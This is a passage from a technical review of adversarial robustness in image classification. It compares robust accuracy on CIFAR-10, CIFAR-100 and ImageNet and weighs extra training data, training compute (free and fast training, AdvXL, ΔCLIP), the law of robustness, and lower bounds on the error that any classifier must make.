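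With the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture, extra training images raised robust accuracy from 57.20% to 65.88% on CIFAR-10, a gain of 8.7 points, and from 30.03% to 36.88% on CIFAR-100, a gain of 6.9 points. (A slightly stronger mixture of attacks lowers the CIFAR-10 figures to 57.14% and 65.87%.) CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, gained less both in percentage points and in log-odds (0.31 compared with 0.37 on CIFAR-10).

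More web images did not always help. In tests with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 57.3% with 200,000 extra images, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. The last difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, but a plausible reason for the lack of improvement is that images match the ten classes less well as more are taken from the web collection. This problem is probably worse for CIFAR-100 because its classes are narrower.

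In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika adversarially trained a network on ImageNet and then adapted it to CIFAR, which raised robust accuracy by about 10 points over the best earlier result. Gowal, Qin and colleagues later got higher scores on both CIFAR datasets without extra data by using a larger network and a better training recipe, so part of the gain from pre-training could be achieved with the original images alone.

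Pre-training may help CIFAR-100 slightly more than CIFAR-10. The four networks that Singh and colleagues trained on ImageNet and adapted to both datasets scored only 22 to 24 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. But there are no versions of these networks without pre-training to compare them with, and the gap is small partly because their CIFAR-10 scores are low.

### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive images, and researchers turned to generative models trained only on the original dataset. Most use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. The generated images help even though the generator was trained only on images that were also available to the classifier.

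Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues argue in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that the extra images need to be varied and to differ from the training images, but don't need to be perfect. As an extreme test, they fitted a bell-curve distribution to the pixel values of each CIFAR-10 class and drew a million images. Adding these extremely blurry images to the training data still raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

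Diffusion images helped much more, raising robust accuracy by 6.3 points with the same network. They also filled gaps between the training images better than ordinary augmentation. When Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues blended pairs of training images, 90% of the results were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image. Diffusion images were closest to a test image as often as to a training image.

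Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, also used a million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a newer model, EDM, and later increased the number of images to 50 million. Their recipe is still the usual starting point, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes it as the state of the art.

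The models in the next table are all WideResNet-70-16 networks, and their scores are the published ones at 8/255. The per-class figures leave out the original training images.

| Extra images | Per class, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gowal, Qin and colleagues) | 0 / 0 | 57.20% | 30.03% | 27.2 |
| Real web images (Gowal, Qin and colleagues) | about 50,000 / probably 5,000 | 65.88% | 36.88% | 29.0 |
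| 1 million from DDPM (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues) | 100,000 / 10,000 | 63.58% | 33.49% | 30.1 |
| 1 million from DDPM (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues) | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64.20% | 34.64% | 29.6 |
| 1 million from EDM (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 100,000 / 10,000 | 65.54% | 38.69% | 26.9 |
| 50 million from EDM (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 5 million / 500,000 | 70.69% | 42.67% | 28.0 |

Robust accuracy rises by 13.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.6 on CIFAR-100 from the first row to the last. The gap between the two datasets in log-odds is nearly unchanged, at 1.14 in the first row and 1.18 in the last. Longer training and other changes to the recipe account for some of the improvement, but both datasets benefited from them.

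### How accuracy depends on the number of images

Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the smaller WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of generated images, keeping the amount of training the same.

| Generated images | Per class | Robust accuracy, best point | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
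| 200,000 | 20,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 500,000 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 5 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first 500,000 generated images raise robust accuracy by 8.4 points and eliminate robust overfitting. The next 49.5 million add less than 2 points, partly because each run drew only about 14 million generated images, counting repeats. With 20 million images available and larger batches, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, doubling the length of training lowered robust accuracy slightly. So a large supply of images is useful mainly because it allows much longer training.

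There is no table like this for CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-10 results can be used to test whether accuracy depends on images per class. A million generated images give CIFAR-100 10,000 per class, the same as 100,000 images on CIFAR-10. Fifty million give it 500,000 per class, the same as 5 million on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 table, the 100,000 and 5 million rows differ by 5.2 points, while the 1 million and 50 million rows differ by only 1.2. If accuracy depended on images per class, CIFAR-100 should gain several points more than CIFAR-10 when the total goes from 1 million to 50 million.

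Increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 50 million raised robust accuracy slightly less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. With WideResNet-28-10, the gains were 3.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. With WideResNet-70-16, they were 4.0 and 5.2 points. The runs with 50 million images also used longer training and larger batches, but these changes were the same for both datasets. Once CIFAR-100 has 10,000 generated images per class, a shortage of images therefore no longer seems to explain why its robust accuracy is lower than CIFAR-10's.

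### Image quality and labels

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as processed by a standard network. A lower FID is better. DDPM had an FID of 3.28 on CIFAR-10 and 5.58 on CIFAR-100, so its CIFAR-100 images were clearly worse. EDM reduced these to 1.82 and 2.09, which removed most of the difference.

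In the comparison of architectures above, replacing a million DDPM images with a million EDM images raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. No other change in the table clearly narrowed the gap between the two datasets.

Better labels may have contributed as much as better images. The two teams that used DDPM did not choose a class for each image, and labeled the images afterwards with an ordinary classifier. Wang, Pang and colleagues chose each image's class before generating it. The ordinary classifiers they trained were correct on 96% of CIFAR-10 test images but only 80% of CIFAR-100 test images, so in the earlier work perhaps one in five labels on the generated CIFAR-100 images was wrong.

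Wrong labels reduce robust accuracy. When Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues labelled their generated CIFAR-10 images with a classifier that was 74% accurate, the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 fell from 63.6% to 59.8%. A loss of this size would be enough to explain most of CIFAR-100's gain from the switch to EDM.

FID is also an imperfect measure of how useful generated images are for training. The generator StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM on CIFAR-10, but training with its images gave 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 60.7% for DDPM's. Since FID compares whole datasets, a good score doesn't guarantee that the images generated for each CIFAR-100 class are varied or belong to that class.

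### Removing images from CIFAR-10

The opposite test is to train on a CIFAR-10 set with only 500 images per class. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of CIFAR-10, tuning the training settings for each size. Robust accuracy rose with subset size, and reaching a given accuracy took many more images under attack than without one. They presented the results as curves, did not test CIFAR-100, and used networks far less robust than current ones. The experiment therefore confirms that removing images lowers robust accuracy, but it gives no good estimate of how much of the CIFAR-100 gap this would explain.

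Even a modern version would be hard to interpret, because a CIFAR-10 set with 500 images per class has only 5,000 images in total, whereas CIFAR-100 has 50,000. A network can learn about edges, textures and shapes from images of other classes, so one trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 set would be at a greater disadvantage than one trained on CIFAR-100.

The number of images per class can also be equalised by comparing CIFAR-100 with extra images to CIFAR-10 without them. Gowal, Qin and colleagues added about 500,000 web images to CIFAR-10 and kept the same settings for CIFAR-100, so their CIFAR-100 model probably had around 5,500 images per class, slightly more than the 5,000 in the original CIFAR-10 set. That model had a robust accuracy of 36.88%, compared with 57.20% for the CIFAR-10 model without extra data. Equalising the number of images per class therefore reduces the gap from 27 points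 to 20, about a quarter.

The 50-million-image CIFAR-100 model had a hundred times as many images per class as the original CIFAR-10 set and trained for much longer, but it still scored 14.5 points lower than the CIFAR-10 model without extra data. More than half of the original gap remains, even though this comparison heavily favours CIFAR-100.

### Are the extra images a fair test?

A serious objection to all of these comparisons is that CIFAR-100 could still be short of independent examples even when it has plenty of images. EDM was trained on the same 500 maple photographs as the classifier, so half a million generated maples may be variations on those photographs and may leave out kinds of maple that none of them show. The real web images have a similar weakness, because a classifier trained on the original 500 images per class selected and labelled them.

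The best evidence for this objection comes from Tiny-ImageNet, which, like CIFAR-100, has 500 training images per class. Without generated images, WideResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 21.56%. Wang, Pang and colleagues raised this to 23.40% by adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, and to 31.30% by instead adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. The second generator, which had learned from many more real photographs, produced a gain about five times as large.

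This result probably overstates the benefit. Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator may have been trained on some of the test images. The two runs also mixed real and generated images in different proportions. The generator trained only on CIFAR-100 was much more useful than the one trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, so there may be less to gain on CIFAR-100. Still, a difference of 8 points is too large to dismiss, so a shortage of real images remains possible even though 50 million generated ones didn't close the gap.

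A reasonable estimate is therefore that the difference in images per class explains a quarter of the gap. The true share could be higher, but it is unlikely to be most of the gap. CIFAR-10 is also short of data, as its large gains from extra images show, and more real images would probably raise its scores too.

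## The cost of adversarial training on large images

By 2019, only laboratories with dozens or hundreds of GPUs had trained models adversarially on ImageNet. If ImageNet models have been undertrained because adversarial training takes so much computation, that could explain part of their lower robust accuracy.

Differences in training computation explain little of the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because their images are the same size and a network needs the same computation per image on both. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained WideResNet-70-16 for 2,000 epochs on each dataset (an epoch is normally one pass through the training images). Wu and colleagues trained their record CIFAR-100 model for 6,000 epochs and their CIFAR-10 model for 10,000. But on CIFAR-10, going from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs raised the same network's robust accuracy by only 2.8 points, so the shorter training on CIFAR-100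 probably accounts for no more than a point or two of the 31-point gap.

### The cost formula

Each attack step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Updating the weights takes one more of each. Training with a $K$-step attack therefore needs about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training for Free!* This gives a simple estimate:

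$$\text{cost} \approx F \times N \times (K+1).$$

$F$ is the number of operations in one forward pass, and $N$ is the number of images the network sees during training, counting repeats. The formula leaves out the backward passes, so the true number of operations is roughly three times as high. That factor is about the same for every network, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

WideResNet-70-16 needs 38.81 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) for one forward pass on a CIFAR image. Its training on CIFAR-10 used 10 attack steps and 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, so the total is

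$$38.81 \times 100{,}000{,}000 \times 11 \approx 4.3\times 10^{10}\ \text{GFLOPs}.$$

The figure of 50,000 images per epoch needs justification, because this model could also draw on 50 million generated images. Wu and colleagues followed the same recipe for 10,000 epochs. At the training speed they report, that would have taken about five years if each epoch covered all the generated images, but just under two days if each epoch had 50,000 images. The smaller number also fits the shorter runs by Wang, Pang and colleagues, in which 400 epochs drew about 14 million generated images, or 70% of the 20 million images that 400 epochs of 50,000 would contain.

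Swin-L, a large transformer, has 59.56% robust accuracy on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues, who trained the 71.0% web-trained model, list Swin-L's total training compute as 5.3×10¹⁰ GFLOPs. That total covers 384 million images with 3 attack steps each, which implies about 34.5 GFLOPs per forward pass.

The table also includes ViT-L/2, the vision transformer that holds the CIFAR-10 record. Its forward-pass compute is an estimate, scaled up from a smaller version in proportion to the number of parameters.

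| | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | Swin-L, ImageNet | ViT-L/2, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 38.81 GFLOPs | 34.5 GFLOPs | about 78 GFLOPs |
| Images seen | 100 million | 384 million | 500 million |
| Attack steps | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Total, in 10¹⁰ GFLOPs | 4.3 | 5.3 | about 43 |
| Operations per pixel value in one forward pass | 12.6 million | 0.23 million | about 25 million |
| Robust accuracy | 70.69% | 59.56% | 74.97% |

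Training Swin-L on ImageNet took slightly more computation than training WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, but Swin-L's robust accuracy is 11 points lower, even with a smaller perturbation budget. Less total computation therefore can't be the reason for the difference. The CIFAR-10 run used about three times as much computation per image, mostly on attack steps, while the ImageNet run processed almost four times as many images.

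The two training runs were closer in how often they repeated real photographs. Swin-L trained on each ImageNet image 300 times. About 80% of the images in the CIFAR-10 run were generated, so that network trained on each real image about 400 times.

The networks differ most in how finely they divide an image. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR image, but one forward pass takes about the same amount of computation because ImageNet networks start by grouping pixels into larger patches. ViT-B/16, a common ImageNet transformer, cuts a 224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, while ViT-L/2 cuts a CIFAR image into 256 patches of 2×2. Swin-L would need 55 times as much computation to match the number of operations WideResNet-70-16 uses per pixel value. Much of that computation would probably be wasted, since neighbouring pixels in a large photograph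 are usually similar.

### Cheaper attacks and shorter training

The earliest robust ImageNet models were trained without these shortcuts. Shafahi and colleagues describe one that trained against a 30-step attack on 128 GPUs, using 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Their own method, "free" adversarial training, computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in a single backward pass and uses them to update both the network and the perturbation. One update makes only a weak attack, so the method trains on each batch of images $m$ times in a row, strengthening the perturbation each time. It also cuts the number of epochs by a factor of $m$, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

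The next table compares free training with ordinary PGD training. Robust accuracy is measured under a 100-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| | Free training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2% in 13 hours | 45.3% in 90 hours (7 steps) |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% in 13 hours | 22.5% in 86 hours (7 steps) |
| ImageNet | 31.8% in 50 hours | 36.3% in 174 hours (2 steps) |

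Free training lost no robust accuracy on the CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet it lost 4.5 points compared with PGD training, even though the PGD training used only two attack steps. A larger network, ResNet-152, made up for most of this loss, reaching 36.0% with free training. It took about 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50 in the table, but still less time than the PGD run.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revisited training with a single large attack step, which had failed in earlier work. They found that it works if the attack starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. On CIFAR-10, this change alone raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44%. The method still fails if the step is too large. Accuracy was 46% with a step of 1.25 times the budget, but 0% with a step of twice the budget. They call this sudden collapse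 catastrophic overfitting.

On ImageNet, "Fast Is Better than Free" combined a single-step attack with lower numerical precision, a short schedule of 15 epochs, and images that started small and grew during training. An epoch took 20 minutes at the smallest image size and 96 minutes at the largest. The whole run took 12 hours on four consumer GPUs and reached 30.2% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 31.1% for free adversarial training in 52 hours. RobustBench lists a lower accuracy for the model, 26.24%, because it uses AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD.

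Wong and colleagues say one-step training is as effective as PGD training, but their CIFAR-10 results don't quite support this. With the same speed improvements, PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the best one-step version reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. One-step training is still a good choice when time is short.

Later ImageNet models mostly kept two or three attack steps and saved compute by shortening training instead. A ConvNeXt-L with the convolutional first layers used by Singh and colleagues processed 128 million images during training and scored 57.7% under AutoAttack. A plain ConvNeXt-L that processed three times as many, using about three times the compute, scored 58.5%. The first model started from pretrained weights, and its total excludes that pretraining, so the real saving was smaller.

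Attacking only a share $s$ of the training images also saves compute, because the last factor in the compute formula becomes $sK+1$. Attacking half of them reduces compute by 44% with a 7-step attack but by only 25% with a single-step attack, so the saving is smallest for runs that already need little compute.

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, attacked only a fixed subset of the images during training, so the network never saw attacked versions of the rest. On CIFAR-10, with an l2 budget of 0.5, attacking every image gave 69.0% robust accuracy, attacking half gave 66.3%, and attacking a tenth gave 52.1%. Robustness also carried over between classes. When they attacked only the cat images, robust accuracy on the other nine classes was 37.8%, compared with almost zero when they trained without attacks.

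Attacking half the images also worked almost as well as full adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. That subset leaves out closely similar classes, such as similar dog breeds, so the gap might be larger on full ImageNet. Images that an ordinary network classified easily were the least useful to attack. Choosing the hardest images worked no better than choosing at random, which requires no extra computation.

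### AdvXL

Wang and colleagues combined several of these economies in a method called AdvXL and used the savings to train on far more data. Training has two stages:

1. **Pre-training** uses small images, usually 112×112, and a weak attack of one or two steps. It takes up most of the images the network sees.
2. **Fine-tuning** uses 224×224 images and a 3-step attack for a much shorter time.

Wang and colleagues tested AdvXL on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, measuring robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255. Pre-training on full-size images gave 54.5%. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels gave 52.5% with a quarter of the computation, and shrinking them to 96 pixels gave 49.9%. Transformers can also skip patches of a full-size image, but skipping a random 75% of them took about as much computation as using 112-pixel images and gave only 46.5%. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision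 Transformers* (2022) had treated changing the image size during training as unusable for these networks, and proposed choosing which patches to drop by how much attention the network gives them. AdvXL's results suggest that shrinking images works better than dropping patches at random, but Wang and colleagues did not test the attention-based method.

The number of attack steps hardly mattered during pre-training, where one, two and three steps all gave between 52.5% and 52.6%. In fine-tuning, one step gave 50.6%, two gave 52.3% and three gave 52.5%. The third step added so little that Swin-L probably lost little by training with 3 steps instead of 10. Without fine-tuning, the network pre-trained on 112-pixel images reached only 39.3%, so the short fine-tuning stage is essential.

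Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL defines mistakes using the text encoder from CLIP, a system that learns to match images with descriptions. The text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching image and different lists for the others in the batch. The attacker alters the image so that its list matches the caption's less closely. Wang and colleagues kept the text encoder frozen, which saves computation. The encoder's size made no real difference, with scores of 62.2% to 62.3% across three sizes.

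### Model size, data and training time

The next table gives the AdvXL results at increasing scale. ImageNet-21K is a labelled collection of about 13 million images that includes ImageNet-1K. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are web collections of about 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned images. After pre-training, every model processed another 38.4 million full-size images in fine-tuning. Compute is in 10¹⁰ GFLOPs.

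| Network | Pre-training data | Images seen in pre-training | Compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
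| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Robust accuracy rises by 15.7 points from the first row to the last. Some of the rows differ in only one respect, so we can trace part of the gain:

- **A larger network**, ViT-L instead of ViT-B, adds 2.2 points on ImageNet-1K.
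- **More varied data**, ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K, adds 1.4 points for ViT-L with the same number of images seen and the same computation.
- **Longer training** on ImageNet-21K adds another 2.2 points and doubles the cost.
- **A still larger network**, ViT-H, adds 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K. This comparison is less clean, because ViT-H also trained on smaller images (84 pixels) and with an extra attack step.

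The remaining 7.7 points, about half of the total, come from replacing ImageNet-21K with DataComp-1B. The new dataset has a hundred times as many different images, with captions instead of labels, and the model also saw 6.5 times as many images in pre-training. A ViT-H trained on ImageNet-21K for 5.12 billion images would separate the effect of the data from that of longer training, but the table has no such run. Wang and colleagues report diminishing gains from longer training on ImageNet-1K, which suggests that the variety of the data matters. This fits the results with generated images on CIFAR-10, where a large supply of images was useful mainly because it made longer training worthwhile.

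A larger network also seems to need more data. ViT-H beat ViT-L by only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K, despite using more than three times as much compute. More compute on ImageNet-1K alone would therefore probably not have closed much of the gap.

The final models went through a further training stage on 336-pixel images. ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% under AutoAttack, and ViT-g/14, with about a billion parameters, reached the record of 71.0%. Training ViT-g/14 took 63.4×10¹⁰ GFLOPs, 12 times as much compute as Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same run with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much compute as Swin-L. They have released the weights of both final models, so other researchers can attack them.

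AdvXL's savings in computation did not produce better models on their own. Its ViT-L took about as much computation to train on ImageNet-1K as the ConvNeXt-L with the short schedule, but it scored 54.7% under PGD, while the ConvNeXt-L scored 57.7% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The ConvNeXt-L had the advantage of earlier training, and AdvXL's ViT-L overtook it only after training on much more data.

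The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet records both required a lot of computation. By the estimate above, training ViT-L/2 for the CIFAR-10 record took about two thirds as much as training ViT-g/14 for the ImageNet record of 71.0%, even though a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values.

### A later model trained on web images

There seems to have been little follow-up at this scale. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues still chose Swin-L and three other models trained only on ImageNet for their main experiments. One successor is *Double Visual Defense* (2025), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AdvXL, trained a model called ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B. They used 5.12 billion images at 112 pixels, 512 million at 224 and 128 million at 336. The attack grew from two steps to four, and the budget rose to 8/255 in the last stage. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

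ΔCLIP was not fine-tuned on ImageNet. It classifies an image by comparing it with the class names, so researchers can test it on any dataset without further training. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 60.0% at 4/255, 11 points below the AdvXL record. The best alternative that took less compute, an existing CLIP model briefly adapted with adversarial training on ImageNet, reached 42.5% in the same test.

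These tests are useful here because they measure one model on all three benchmarks with the same budget. The researchers attacked 1,000 images per dataset, so the robust accuracies could be off by about three points. They used only two of AutoAttack's methods, and a full AutoAttack would probably lower the accuracies.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Survival rate |
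|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.1% | 68.0% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78.1% | 43.8% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 74.8% | 60.0% | 80% |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 77.0% | 66.8% | 87% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 91.7% | 88.0% | 96% |

Even a model that was not trained on CIFAR-100's 500 images per class scores 24 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. This is further evidence that a shortage of training images is not the main reason for the gap. The high scores on flowers and cars also confirm that robust accuracy can be high on a dataset with 100 or 200 classes.

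The comparison between ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets is harder to interpret. Enlarging the tiny CIFAR images for a network built for 336-pixel photographs makes them blurry and unlike most of the network's training data. This may explain why CIFAR-10 has a lower survival rate than ImageNet, and it may hurt CIFAR-100 more, since its classes depend on finer details.

### Do robust ImageNet models need more parameters?

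Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason why large images might require much larger networks. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves a given l2 distance. A robust classifier needs a small $L$. Their theorem concerns a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy training examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, such a model must have

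$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $n\times d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The core of the proof assumes that the labels are random, either +1 or −1.

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of the data stay close to their average. A smooth function can then rarely be near +1 on some examples and near −1 on others, and the probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
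2. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ functions that differ noticeably from each other.
3. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

The rule appears to fit the benchmarks well. For CIFAR-10, $n\times d$ is about 154 million, and WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters. For ImageNet-1K, $n\times d$ is about 193 billion, nearly a thousand times the number of parameters in Swin-L.

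However, the number of pixel values is probably the wrong $d$, because real images vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke guess that ImageNet's effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than its pixel count, and conclude that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They call this highly speculative. Their estimate also assumes 14 million images, the size of the full ImageNet, and falls to roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters with ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million. They also cite an estimate that the effective dimension is only about 40, which would reduce the requirement to about 50 million parameters, fewer than ViT-B/16 has. The prediction varies too much to show whether current networks are too small.

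The dependence on image size also rests on isoperimetry, an assumption about how images are distributed. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped this assumption and obtained a bound of about $\sqrt{n/p}$, which does not depend on $d$. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that a weaker form of the assumption is enough to keep $d$ in the bound. Peter also notes that having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness, since one simple type of model stays non-robust at any size.

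None of this helps explain CIFAR-100's lower scores. The dataset has the same $n$ and $d$ as CIFAR-10, and in Peter's version for models with several outputs, the bound does not get stronger with more outputs.

In practice, the theorem's most important condition is that the model fits its training data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can prevent such a close fit, and researchers already use it against robust overfitting. Very large datasets may have the same effect. By the $n\times d$ rule, a model trained on DataComp-1B's 1.3 billion images should need about 50 billion parameters, even with an effective dimension of only 40. ViT-g/14 has about one billion and is still the most robust ImageNet model. Its pre-training used each web image only about four times, so it probably never fitted the images closely enough for the theorem to apply.

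## Whether harder datasets have a lower ceiling

A dataset's ceiling is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on it at a given perturbation budget. Robust accuracy may be lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because their ceilings are lower, or because researchers have made less progress on them. We can't tell from the record accuracies where the ceilings are, since neither CIFAR record has clearly levelled off.

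A proof that every classifier must fail on some share of the images would be better evidence, as would scores that level off at different accuracies on different datasets as researchers add data and computation. Measurements of how often people misclassify the attacked images would also help. All three kinds of evidence exist for CIFAR-10, but the results conflict. Most of the evidence for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet is indirect.

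### Distances between classes

If two images from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them, and no classifier can be right about both. To look for such pairs, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020). The table gives the smallest distances they found, in levels out of 255.

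| | Twice the budget | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 188 | 207 |
| SVHN | 16 | 24 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 54 | 56 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 8 | 46 | 57 |

Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes. Yang and colleagues assumed a perturbation budget of about 1.3/255 for it, but even at the standard 4/255 its classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust in principle. The exceptions were a handful of very noisy images and duplicates in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

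Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever all classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker's budget is at most $r$. Their classifier chooses the class that has a member closest to the image. If an attacker moves an image $x$ to $x'$, then

$$\mathrm{dist}(x', \text{own class}) \le r, \qquad \mathrm{dist}(x', \text{any other class}) \ge 2r - r = r,$$

so the correct class remains the closest.

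This classifier requires every image that could belong to each class, but a real one has only the training images. A CIFAR-10 test image is at least 56 levels from every training image of another class, but it may be just as far from those of its own class. The l-infinity distance depends only on the single pixel value that differs most, so almost any two photographs are far apart. For example, shifting a picture of a cat by one pixel could change a value along the edge of an ear by 100 levels.

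Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect robustness on new images, but they argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" tested whether images from different classes are more than twice the attack radius apart, but it did not measure CIFAR-100 or full ImageNet. CIFAR-100 would probably pass unless it contains near copies with different labels. For any one image, 99% of the others belong to different classes, compared with 90% in CIFAR-10, so the nearest of them should be only slightly closer. If nearly every collection of photographs passes, the test can't be used to distinguish easy datasets from hard ones.

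A limited set of images may not be enough to find a perfectly robust classifier, even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this point with a family of problems that always have a perfectly robust classifier, much as Schmidt and colleagues do with their toy problem. In practice, a ceiling that can't be reached with the available images looks the same as a lower ceiling.

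### Lower bounds on the error of any classifier

When some images are close enough to conflict, it is possible to calculate how many errors they force. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did this for two classes with the same number of images:

1. Measure the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other.
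2. Mark each pair that is no more than 2ε apart.
3. Find the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice.

Any classifier must fail on at least one image of each pair, so if a share $m$ of each class is paired, the error is at least $m/2$. This bound is exact for the sampled images, because some classifier achieves it. For 2,000 cats and 2,000 horses from CIFAR-10, the bound stayed at zero up to an l-infinity budget of about 0.2 (51/255), more than six times the standard budget.

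With more than two classes, pairs are not enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, let the classifier answer at random and write $q_v$ for the probability that it classifies image $v$ correctly under attack. They then solve

$$\max_q \frac{1}{n}\sum_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0, \quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every } e,$$

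where each $e$ is a single image or a group of images from different classes that an attacker could turn into one identical image. The probabilities in a group can't add up to more than 1, since the classifier would have to give the same answer, or the same random mix of answers, to all of them.

Extra classes could lower the ceiling by letting the attacker make images from more than two classes identical. Given three images from three classes, if the attacker can make any two identical but not all three, the best classifier gets each one right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, average accuracy can't exceed a third. On CIFAR-10, this hardly lowers the ceiling. At an l2 budget of 4, Dai and colleagues found about 100 times as many triples as pairs that the attacker could make identical, but including the triples did not noticeably raise the minimum error.

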